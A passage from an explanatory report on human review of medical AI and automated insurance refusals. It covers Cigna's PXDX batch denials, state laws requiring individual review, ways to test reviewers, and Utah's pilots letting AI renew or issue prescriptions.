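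Benefits and harms are also harder to detect in real care, because most patients recover whatever the clinician does. About 98% of patients in both groups of the Kenyan trial had no treatment failure. Detecting a modest effect on rare events such as deaths and hospital admissions would have taken more than 100,000 patients, according to simulations that Agweyu and colleagues cite. Few hospitals could run a trial that large for each new version of a model, but many could measure how often their clinicians correct its errors and how often they override its correct outputs.

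## What a meaningful review requires

A doctor can sign a decision without having reviewed it. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on internal documents from Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 payment requests on medical grounds, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

### Refusals at 1.2 seconds each

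Cigna's system, PXDX (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compared each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses that the company accepted for it. If the two didn't match, the software marked the claim for refusal and a doctor signed the refusal. Former employees said that doctors signed in batches without opening patients' files, and one said that signing 50 claims took ten seconds. Comparing a claim with a list doesn't require machine learning, so PXDX was probably much simpler than the bleed detector. But Cigna's doctors were in the same position as a radiologist who signs the detector's draft reports without reading them.

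One of these doctors refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022. Working eight hours a day for 40 days and doing nothing else, the doctor would have had less than ten seconds for each claim.

Many of the refusals would not have saved money if each claim had been properly reviewed. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a refusal in the usual way, with a nurse and then a doctor, can cost a few hundred dollars. Before adding a test for nerve damage to the list, Cigna estimated in 2014 that the change would lead to more than 17,800 extra refusals a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal. A proper review would probably have cost more than that.

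Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said that PXDX speeds up payment for routine screenings and doesn't deny anyone care, because the reviews happen after treatment. That last point is fair, but patients whose claims are rejected still get the bill. Cigna twice refused to pay for one patient's $350 vitamin D test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that it had been necessary.

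Patients sued Cigna in a federal court in California in July 2023. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), they accuse it of refusing thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review". Hilton's *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims* reports that Cigna called the suit "baseless" and said it uses PXDX for only a small subset of services. In March 2025 the judge let part of the case proceed, but dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits and let the plaintiffs amend them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). He also accepted that three plaintiffs lacked standing to claim that PXDX had denied their treatment, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

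The case is still far from a verdict. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), which the two sides filed in August, lists two remaining plaintiffs. It proposes an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to file their arguments for a class action. The existing schedule set the trial for November 30, 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

### Laws on insurers' refusals

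When Cigna's doctors were signing coverage refusals in batches, many states already required a doctor to review refusals made on medical grounds. Newer laws add rules for software. *An Innovative Solution for Robo-Denials* (Monahan, 2026), a review of an article by the law professor Jennifer Oliva, cites a survey in which 84% of health insurers used AI or machine learning.

California's SB 1120, a 2024 law, forbids software to refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed professional who is competent in the clinical issues may do that, and they must review and consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). The law covers simple algorithms as well as AI, and reviews after treatment as well as before, so it should apply to a system like PXDX.

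Other states followed with their own laws. The American Medical Association's *State Legislative Activity* (2025) describes the laws from 2025, and the National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) compares four from 2026. The table shows how eight of these laws apply to a doctor who signs 50 refusals at once without opening a file.

| Law | What must happen before a refusal | Would the batch signature comply? |
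|---|---|---|
| California, SB 1120 (2024) | A competent professional considers the recommendation, history and circumstances | No |
| Arizona, HB 2175 (2025) | The medical director must "individually review" the refusal and use independent medical judgment | No |
| Nebraska, LB 77 (2025) | AI may not be the sole basis | Arguable |
| Texas, SB 815 (2025) | No automated system may make the refusal, "wholly or partly" | Probably not |
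| Washington, SB 5395 (2026) | A licensed professional considers the same three things as in California | No |
| Utah, SB 319 (2026) | The reviewer uses independent medical judgment and doesn't rely solely on another source's recommendation | Probably not |
| Iowa, HF 2635 (2026) | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer decides, and AI may not be the sole basis | Arguable |
| Georgia, SB 444 (2026) | A clinical peer takes part in a review, and AI may not supersede the peer's judgment | Arguable |

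None of these laws appears to define a review by its method or length. California gives insurers at most five business days for most decisions made before or during treatment, and 72 hours for urgent ones, but no law in the table sets a minimum time. The lists in California and Washington are the most useful part, because a doctor who never opened the file can't have considered the patient's history. However, a doctor who opened it for five seconds could still claim to have considered the history. Georgia's *S. B. 444* is looser because it only requires a review in which a clinical peer "participates", and a signature might be enough.

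Indiana's HB 1271 is narrower, but it specifies what the reviewer must read. It bars insurers from relying on AI alone to pay for a cheaper service than the one billed, unless a health professional has reviewed the patient's medical record (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026, *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare*).

The Florida House of Representatives' *CS/CS/HB 527* (2026) came closest to defining a review. It would have required a qualified person to analyse the facts of the claim and the policy independently of any AI system, and to check the accuracy of the AI's output, before deciding. The insurer would have had to record who decided, when and why, which would have made it easy to spot fifty refusals with the same time stamp. The House passed the bill on March 5, 2026, and it died in a Senate committee eight days later, according to FastDemocracy's *Mandatory Human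 Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials*. The Louisiana Legislature considered a bill requiring the signature of a physician who had "personally reviewed the medical record". This appears to be a bill that the state Senate withdrew in May.

State laws also don't protect many patients, because ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits, overrides many state requirements for employers' health plans. A federal bill, the Doctors Not AI Act, would allow only licensed professionals nationwide to issue these insurance refusals, according to one of its sponsors (Barrett, 2026, *Protecting Patients From AI Insurance Denials*). It would also bar reviewers from presuming that an AI output is valid (Skeete, 2026, *Doctors Not AI Act of 2026*). Meanwhile, the federal government is moving towards more automation in its own insurance. In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot in six states, including Arizona,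 in which technology companies use AI to help decide certain claims.

Cristante (2026), in *Can AI Replace Doctors?*, writes that Arizona's law will work only if reviewers don't rubber-stamp the software's decisions, and that many people fear reviewers lack the time, expertise or incentives to review them properly. A legislature can't provide these just by requiring that review be "independent".

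### Six conditions and how to test them

An insurer's doctor deciding whether to pay and a radiologist deciding whether there is a bleed need much the same things to catch a computer's mistake. A hospital can test for each of these things.

1. Competence in the task. The reviewer has to be able to do the work without the AI. To test this, the hospital gives her old cases with known answers, switches the AI off and compares her results with those of good colleagues. It should repeat the test every year or so, because her skill may fade, and her licence won't reveal that.

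2. Access to the underlying evidence. She needs the scan, earlier scans and the patient's notes, not just the AI's summary of them. The test is whether she can open all of these from the screen where she signs, and whether the logs show that she does. For a risk score, she also needs the score's record on similar patients. Former Cigna doctors complained that the claims they refused lacked even basic facts such as the patient's race and gender.

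3. Enough time. The hospital times some careful reviews with no queue waiting, multiplies the result by the number of outputs and compares the total with the length of the shift.

4. Authority to override without penalty. An auditor can pick 20 recent overrides and find out whether each took effect without a manager's approval, and whether the clinician's pay, rating or workload suffered. The auditor should also compare the clicks needed to accept an output with those needed to reject it. California's governor vetoed a bill that would have protected overrides. In Congress, a 2025 bill that would require timely overrides and forbid retaliation has not advanced since its introduction, according to congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act*.

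5. A judgment that the AI has not already formed. As in the triage example, the reviewer records her own opinion on a sample of cases before she sees the output. If she later switches to the AI's answer about as often when it is wrong as when it is right, she is deferring to it and not weighing it. This condition is hard to meet when the AI also wrote the summary from which she forms her opinion.

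6. Feedback on outcomes. She should regularly learn what happened to patients after she accepted or rejected the AI's advice. The test is simply to ask her how last month's overrides turned out. At Cigna, a doctor might have learned of a wrong refusal when a patient appealed, but the company expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal.

A reviewer who lacks competence, evidence, time or authority can hardly correct the AI's errors, however conscientious she is. Reading the case first without the AI and getting feedback on outcomes probably affect how many errors she corrects, not whether she can correct any. The EU's AI Act would not require hospitals to provide either.

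### When the list is longer than the shift

Time is the easiest condition to check on paper. Suppose a hospital gives one clinician 300 AI outputs to review in an eight-hour shift, and each proper review takes two minutes:

300 × 2 minutes = 600 minutes = 10 hours

A clinician who spends two minutes reviewing each AI output can't finish 300 in an eight-hour shift. She could review 240 if she never took a break, or 195 if breaks, phone calls and handovers took an hour and a half. To finish all 300 without a break, she would have to cut each review to 96 seconds. If she kept to two minutes and took no breaks, 60 outputs would be left over from every shift, and after five shifts the backlog would be as long as a whole day's list.

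Review times may also vary widely around the average. If 270 of the outputs take one minute each and the other 30 take 11 minutes each, the total is still ten hours, but the 30 hard cases use more than half of it. A hurried reviewer would then save the most time by shortening the reviews that matter most.

The hospital can add a second reviewer, shorten the list, or openly decide to leave some outputs unreviewed. If it leaves the list as it is, some outputs will still go unreviewed, but without an open decision. At two minutes each, reviewing Cigna's 300,000 refusals would have taken 10,000 hours, the full-time work of about 31 doctors for two months. Alan Muney, the former paediatrician who developed PXDX, told ProPublica that reviewing each refusal manually would have meant hiring many more doctors.

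### Review designs

The order of the work also affects which errors a reviewer catches. The bleed detector in the earlier example flagged 117 of 1,000 scans, including 19 of the 20 real bleeds. Suppose the radiologist, reading alone, would miss two of those 19 bleeds and never report a bleed that isn't there. She and the detector would disagree on about 100 scans.

| Design | Radiologists' time per 1,000 scans | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
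|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician first, then AI | 70 hours | Bleeds she overlooked | Bleeds that both overlook |
| AI first, then clinician | 67 hours, perhaps less | False flags | Bleeds the AI didn't flag |
| Double reading, with the AI as one reader, and arbitration | 73 hours | Mistakes that only one reader makes | Mistakes that both make |
| Review of flagged scans only | 8 hours | False flags | Every bleed the AI didn't flag |
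| Later audit of 5% of the unflagged scans | 3 hours | Repeated faults in the software | Most single mistakes |

In a clinician-first design, the radiologist reads the scan and records her finding before she sees the AI's flag. If they disagree, she spends two more minutes on the scan and makes the final decision. The AI can't shape her first opinion, and the hospital gets a record of every disagreement. But this design saves no reading time, and she may stick to her first opinion when the flag is correct, as clinicians in the Kenyan clinics often did when given sound advice. The design is probably the best choice for a rare and dangerous finding that she might overlook.

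When the AI reads a scan first, any flag is already on the screen when the clinician opens it. She can go straight to the marked region, which may be faster, and dismiss the flag if it points to a normal vein. The danger is that she may read scans without a flag less carefully, as breast-screening readers seemed to do with cancers that the AI missed. A hospital could reduce this risk by showing her only the flags and never a message that a scan is clean, although she would soon learn that no flag means the AI found nothing.

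In double reading with arbitration, the radiologist and the AI each read the scan without seeing the other's result, and a second radiologist settles disagreements, ideally without knowing which opinion came from the AI. If the AI misses 5% of bleeds, the radiologist misses 10%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 0.5%. But an AI trained on radiologists' labels may miss the same faint bleeds they do, and in the worst case both would miss 5%. Two human readers would take about 133 hours before any arbitration, so using the AI as one reader saves a great deal of time.

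Reviewing only flagged scans saves nearly 59 hours, but nobody looks at the clean results, which is where a missed bleed would be. The insurance laws instead have a person check the output that could hurt the patient. The Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026), for example, lets algorithms approve requests but requires human review before a refusal. A hospital could copy this by having the software flag every scan it can't confidently clear, not just probable bleeds. The radiologist would have more to read, but she would spend her time on the scans where the software might miss a bleed.

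In a later audit, the software's results take effect first, and a radiologist reads a sample of the scans afterwards. Auditing 5% of the scans the software marked clean gives only a 5% chance of including a given missed bleed, and even then it may be too late for the patient. The purpose of an audit is to check whether the software still works, for example after a scanner upgrade, and that takes many scans. If a radiologist audits 300 scans marked clean and finds no missed bleeds, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.2% at the same confidence takes about 1,500 scans, or 100 hours of reading.

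Delayed sign-off suits consultations more than scans. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested it with a version of AMIE, Google's experimental system for medical conversations. The AI asked patients about their symptoms by text chat but gave them no individual medical advice. It then sent a primary care physician a draft summary, diagnosis and plan, which the physician could edit before deciding what to tell the patient.

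In 60 simulated cases with actors as patients, the researchers compared the AI with nurse practitioners, physician assistants and physicians who took histories under the same ban on advice. The AI gathered better information, and the final decisions after a physician's review were also better. Reviewing its work took less time than physicians' full consultations had taken in earlier research. The researchers acknowledged that the trial probably underestimated the clinicians, who don't normally work by text chat or withhold all advice.

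The physician who signs off later can catch a diagnosis that doesn't fit the recorded symptoms, but she will have trouble noticing a question that the AI never asked. If a patient with a headache fell off a ladder last week and the AI didn't ask about injuries, the transcript can still look complete. She can contact the patient, but that takes time, and she first has to suspect that something is missing. Delayed sign-off also doesn't suit emergencies, because the patient has to wait for the advice.

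### What a hospital can measure

Hospitals can use their logs to measure how long each review took. A radiologist who signs a report after three seconds almost certainly hasn't read it, but a report that stayed open for ten minutes isn't good evidence of a careful review, because she may have been away from her desk. The share of reviews shorter than some plausible minimum is therefore more informative than the average review time, especially when the logs also show whether she opened the images.

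The override rate, the share of AI outputs that clinicians reject, is a tempting measure but easy to misread. Suppose two hospitals each process 1,000 outputs, and clinicians at each hospital override 20.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| AI errors before review | 20 | 100 |
| Errors the clinicians corrected | 20 | 15 |
| Correct outputs they wrongly overturned | 0 | 5 |
| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
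| Errors after review | 0 | 90 |

The override rate alone, like the triage nurses' 98% agreement, doesn't show whether clinicians are checking the AI's outputs, and they could meet a target for overrides by rejecting correct ones. A sudden change in the rate is more informative because it may follow a software update or a new workload, but someone still has to investigate the cause.

Some of the new insurance laws require even less useful data. Washington requires insurers to report the percentage of refusals that AI aided, and Maryland requires them to report whether they used AI or another software tool in their refusals. Neither requirement shows how often reviewers overruled the software's recommendation to refuse. Similarly, former Cigna doctors said the company's monthly scorecards counted how many claims each doctor refused through PXDX, which measures speed but not accuracy.

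A hospital can directly measure how many of the AI's mistakes a reviewer catches by planting errors. Airports do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of passengers' bags. The hospital would add old scans with known answers to a radiologist's list, pair them with deliberately wrong AI outputs, and remove them before they could affect anyone's care. If she caught 35 of 50 errors, her true detection rate would probably be between about 56% and 81%. The hospital should also include old scans with correct AI outputs to measure how often she wrongly rejects those outputs.

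The clinicians should know that the hospital plants errors but not which cases contain them. The planted errors also have to be rare. A radiologist who expects one in every ten scans will be more suspicious than usual, so the test will overstate how well she ordinarily reviews. Fifty planted scans take more than three hours to read, and the hospital has to include that time when it calculates staffing.

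The last measure is what happened after each override. If a radiologist rejects a flag and a later scan shows a bleed, the AI was probably right. A hospital that follows up every disagreement will learn whether to trust the radiologist or the AI more, and for which patients. It also has to follow up some cases where they agreed, or it will miss the mistakes they share.

Insurers' appeals provide a rough version of this measure. According to ProPublica, a congressional committee chair noted in 2023 that patients in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for people on Medicare) appealed about one in five refusals of prior authorisation and won about 80% of those appeals. So appeals reversed roughly 16% of all these refusals. The share that was wrong could be much higher, because many patients with a good case never appeal, but it isn't 80%, because patients with a good case are more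 likely to appeal. These figures cover requests made before treatment and don't measure PXDX itself.

Hospitals may hesitate to collect such data because a patient's lawyer could ask for it. The congress.wiki summary of the Right to Override Act warns that override records could be disclosed in malpractice cases and expose clinicians to legal risk. That risk is real, but a hospital without the data can't show that its reviews work.

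### Whether oversight rules make things worse

Some scholars think rules requiring human oversight can do harm even when everyone obeys them. Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the required oversight. The policies then create a false sense of security. Agencies adopt flawed algorithms because a person is supposed to catch the errors, and both the agency and the vendor can blame that person when errors get through.

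Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers fall into a trap when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and expect the strengths of both. They call this the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". A person and a machine together can have problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias, or a reviewer whose attention fades because the software is nearly always right.

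PXDX fits this criticism closely. A former Cigna official who helped conceive it told ProPublica that the team thought it "might fall into a legal gray zone" and that the company's lawyers approved it. The doctors' signatures seem to have added little medical judgment, but they made automated refusals look like doctors' decisions. Patients might have been more inclined to challenge refusals that were openly automated.

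One reply is that even a rule people ignore gives patients something to enforce. The plaintiffs in California can sue over the lack of individual review partly because state law required it. This is a good reason to have the rule but not to rely on it, because more than three years after the suit began, the parties were still taking depositions.

Another reply is that Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad for medicine. Most of the policies in his study concern government decisions, where an official often can't check a prediction about someone's future behaviour. A radiologist can check an AI's reading against the scan, and the Swedish mammography trial suggests that such checks can work. Green's objection is much stronger for risk scores and for insurers' batch refusals.

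Without the oversight rule, a hospital that wants to save money would still buy the detector, but it would have no duty to let anyone question the software.

The critics mainly want to reform oversight, not abolish it. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that its proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before adopting the system. Crootof, Kaminski and Price want lawmakers to regulate the person and the machine as one system and to decide what the person is there to do, such as correct errors, explain a decision to the patient, or just slow the process down. A reviewer who has to correct errors needs the scan and four minutes to review it, while one who has to explain a refusal needs time to talk to the patient, and how well she catches planted errors matters less.

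Their objection is therefore strongest against laws that ask only for some human involvement, like the bans on using AI as the "sole basis" for a refusal. It is much weaker against a rule that lets a hospital cite its clinicians' review as a safeguard only if it has measured how many errors they catch. Such a rule would be expensive for small organisations. A family practice with two doctors can't run a useful test with planted errors, so the developer or a professional body would have to run it across many practices and publish the results.

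## AI that acts without a clinician's approval

Some machines have made clinical decisions by themselves for years. A public defibrillator analyses a collapsed person's heart rhythm and allows a shock only if a shock could correct it. Some insulin pumps adjust the dose every few minutes from a glucose sensor's readings. These decisions are narrow, and waiting for a doctor would be worse for the patient than letting the machine decide. Regulators have since applied similar reasoning to a few AI systems that read medical images, and Utah has applied it to prescriptions.

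### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices, so people with diabetes need regular eye examinations, but many don't get them. In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which detects this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. An assistant in a family doctor's clinic photographs both eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to analyse, the assistant retakes them, and if the new ones are also too poor, the patient goes to a specialist.

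The authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease. It excludes people with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, who need to see a specialist anyway. The software doesn't test for glaucoma or other eye diseases, so a patient with a negative result may still have one of them.

*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) enrolled 900 patients at ten clinics and compared the software with an expert image-reading centre. The software found 87.2% of the patients who had more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. If 100 of 1,000 patients have more than mild retinopathy, the software would refer about 87 of them, along with 84 patients who don't have it, and tell the other 13 who do to come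 back in a year. Missing those 13 may be tolerable because the disease usually develops over years, but missing the same share of brain bleeds would not be.

The benefit comes largely from testing people who would otherwise go untested. Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, randomised 164 people aged 8 to 21, all younger than the authorisation allows. Everyone offered the AI test during a diabetes appointment completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye doctor.

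The developer, Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for the software's diagnosis when clinics use the software as directed. The clinic still has to arrange the referral. Use has grown slowly, and Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) counted only about 15,000 insurance claims for this type of test in the United States by mid-2023.

### X-rays that no radiologist reads

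ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, is closer to the overnight "no bleed" reports in the earlier example. It received EU certification in 2022 as a class IIb device. It reports a chest X-ray by itself only if it classifies the X-ray as normal with high confidence, and passes all others to a radiologist. Oxipit first runs it on a hospital's old X-rays, then has radiologists check its reports, and only then lets it report alone.

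In *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (2023), Plesner, Müller and colleagues tested the ChestLink software on the chest X-rays of 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. Expert readers judged 1,100 of the X-rays abnormal, and the software recognised 1,090 of these. The radiologists' original reports had described only about 72% of the abnormal X-rays as abnormal, although some radiologists may have left out minor or already known findings.

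This caution made the software much less useful. It cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or less than 8% of all X-rays in the study. It also cleared ten abnormal ones, so about one in 13 of the reports it would have issued alone was wrong, and one of those missed a critical finding. The error rate should be far lower among healthy people, because these were hospital patients and most had abnormal X-rays. A hospital therefore has to measure the error rate on its own patients before it stops checking the X-rays the software clears.

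Oxipit doesn't appear to have made a public promise on liability like the one Digital Diagnostics made. Italy's Law 132 seems to forbid these reports despite the certification.

### Utah's waiver

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend state rules for an AI company. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can do so only together with the agency that regulates the industry. In October 2025 the office signed an agreement with the state's licensing division and Doctronic, a company that offers a free medical chatbot and paid video visits. The programme under this agreement started in January 2026.

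The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lets Doctronic's AI authorise renewals of existing prescriptions for Utah residents. The state promises not to enforce its ban on unlicensed practice against these renewals, and relaxes several telehealth rules. California's natural-person rule would forbid the same service.

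The division also promises not to discipline a Doctronic clinician who relies on the AI "solely by being the named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient. A doctor who reviews a renewal does more than serve as the named prescriber, so this wording may leave her more exposed to discipline than a doctor who never reviews one.

Patients keep every legal remedy they had before. Doctronic is responsible for monitoring the system and must cover the state agencies' losses if somebody sues them over its work.

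### How a renewal works

Suppose a man in rural Utah is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug.

1. He creates an account, proves his identity and acknowledges that he is dealing with AI.
2. He photographs the bottle or its label. The software matches the name and drug, and checks a national pharmacy database for a newer prescription.
3. The AI asks why he takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and any blood tests he should have had.
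4. If his answers fit the guidelines, the AI sends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days to his pharmacy. It can't change the dose or start a new drug.
5. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it goes to a Utah-licensed doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for one.

Doctronic charged $4 per renewal at first and offered a free video visit to patients whose requests the AI didn't clear, according to Medical Economics (2026).

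The programme covers about 190 drugs. It excludes controlled substances, such as opioids, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company also left out all injectables. The agreement's list omits lithium, digoxin and methotrexate, which need careful monitoring. But it includes some drugs that carry more risk than the term "routine renewal" suggests: antidepressants, the blood thinner apixaban, and flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug that can cause dangerous rhythms in some patients.

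A pharmacist quoted in Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, but a pharmacist can. Doctronic also doesn't alert the patient's family doctor to the renewal. It leaves that to the patient, although the renewal does enter the shared pharmacy database, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

### From every renewal to a sample

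| Phase in the agreement | Patients | Doctors' review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts give different numbers. Medical Economics describes a much stricter rule of 250 reviews for each class of drug, while Fierce Healthcare describes a much looser one, with a 10% sample already in phase two. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the numbers may have changed.

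The agreement lists what Doctronic must measure before it advances, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but sets no score it must reach. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among 250, the true rate could be as high as 1.2%, at 95% confidence.

According to Fierce Healthcare, doctors were still approving every renewal about seven months after the launch, so the best-known example of autonomous prescribing was still working as decision support.

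### What the first five months showed

The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information, a second doctor looked at the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. Doctors thought 69% of the requests that the AI declined to clear needed a human, and that the AI had been overly cautious about the other 31%.

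Out of 100 requests, the AI would recommend 72 renewals. One doctor would question six or seven of these, and a second doctor would agree with the first about roughly two. The AI would pass the other 28 requests to a doctor, about nine of them needlessly.

These figures are encouraging but probably make the AI look better than it is. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They judged each case on the information the AI had gathered, so they couldn't notice a symptom it hadn't asked about. The second review could only raise the agreement rate, because nobody rechecked renewals that the first doctor had approved.

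The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, counters that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is a fair standard for agreement, but two doctors can agree and both be wrong. In a letter on the pilot, the American College of Physicians objected that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. Patient outcomes would be better evidence.

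In an early status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy recorded no serious safety incidents. It also reported that outside testers had found weaknesses when users deliberately tried to mislead the system, and that it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. This would spare some patients an unnecessary appointment, but the published agreement rates apply only to the current, more cautious version.

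### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the programme immediately. They had learned of it only after it launched. In their view, each renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, and patients who keep renewing without one may spend years on the wrong treatment.

The state refused to suspend the pilot the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan, that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. They also complained that the board had acted outside a public meeting. The board only advises the department, so it couldn't force a suspension.

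The state's answer was good for phase one, when stopping the programme would have protected few patients, but weaker for the later phases, which most worried the board. However, the board compared the AI with an ideal renewal by a clinician. Doctronic plausibly argues in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. In its May *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether renewals should require access to the patient's health record, and compared such access with the information clinicians ordinarily have. The slides for the board list stricter requirements on records and continuity of care, clearer liability terms and the removal of one drug. The office and the board have since formed a joint working group.

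### The FDA's position

Doctronic's executives consider their service part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). They would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The federal exemption for decision support covers recommendations to a health professional, so it hardly seems to apply to software that authorises a prescription itself. But the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

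Because of the FDA's restraint, Doctronic had to meet a much lower standard than IDx-DR, which had to pass a trial of the exact task it would perform. Doctronic's proposal relied on a study in which a team that included both of the company's founders compared its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care visits. The AI's treatment plans matched the clinicians' in 99.2% of cases, but diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from deciding whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner.

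### More companies and a first prescription

Utah's agreement with Legion Health, which offers psychiatric care, also covers prescription renewals. The Utah Department of Commerce excludes controlled substances, benzodiazepines and antipsychotics, and requires the AI to pass a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidality, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy. A doctor must review the first 250 requests.

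In October 2026, Utah allowed Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). When an AI renews a prescription, a clinician has already examined the patient and chosen the drug, but Nolla's system makes that choice itself. Acne is a fairly safe condition to start with, but some acne drugs can harm a fetus, so the risk depends largely on which drugs the state allows.

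Nolla's pilot was one of three new ones that month. The other two cover prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that people outside the state government will help evaluate the pilots. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI as participating companies, and two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have signed on. The slides for the medical board mention about 40 further proposals.

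Doctronic's original 12-month term ran out in late October 2026. The agreement allows one extension of up to a year.

### Bills to license AI

Utah's waivers are temporary. The *Clinical AI Services Act* would make such services permanent. It is a model bill for states to copy, written by the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), an association of mostly conservative state legislators and businesses. ALEC posted it as a draft before its members voted, and it has no legal force.

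The bill would license companies, not programs, as a new type of healthcare provider. A company could get a licence for AI that, without human supervision, diagnoses, treats and prescribes drugs other than controlled substances. It would start with a provisional licence. To get a full one, it would normally need two years of results at least as good as those of a reasonably prudent clinician. The company would need malpractice insurance, a bond of at least $50,000 and a physician as medical director.

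Other provisions favour the companies. If the state took more than 90 days to decide on a complete application, the company would generally get a provisional licence automatically for up to 90 days, once an official had sworn that it met the requirements. Medical boards could not restrict the licensed services. A state could cap compensation for pain and suffering while a service was still provisional and its risks were least known.

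The company would have to insure itself for the full period in which patients can sue, plus a year, but would only have to keep records for two years on how each version of its AI worked. In a state where patients have more than two years to sue, a patient could bring a valid claim after the company had deleted the best evidence. The records would also exclude any parts of another company's language model that the company couldn't access, and the error could have arisen there.

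A federal bill, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), would let an AI system count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. Because the bill requires both, a company could not avoid the FDA as Doctronic has. The bill went to a House committee in January 2025 and seems to have gone no further. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027. ABC News reports that legislators in Iowa, Idaho and other states have introduced their own licensing bills.

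Some doctors want to rule out licences for AI. Tyroch (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice*, asked the American Medical Association to draft two model laws. One would stop AI from substituting for a physician in prescribing or managing care. The other would stop the Federation of State Medical Boards from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The federation doesn't issue licences, so the second law would do little to stop a state legislature from creating them. Tyroch submitted the resolution to the association's section for doctors in private practice before the June 2026 meeting. The policies the association announced afterwards were milder and included a study of proposals to license AI.

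### The case for relaxing the rule

The argument for letting AI act alone is that it is more accurate than clinicians at some tasks, that their review adds little or makes the result worse, and that there are too few clinicians to review everything. If all of this is true of a task, requiring a clinician's approval makes patients wait for a worse decision.

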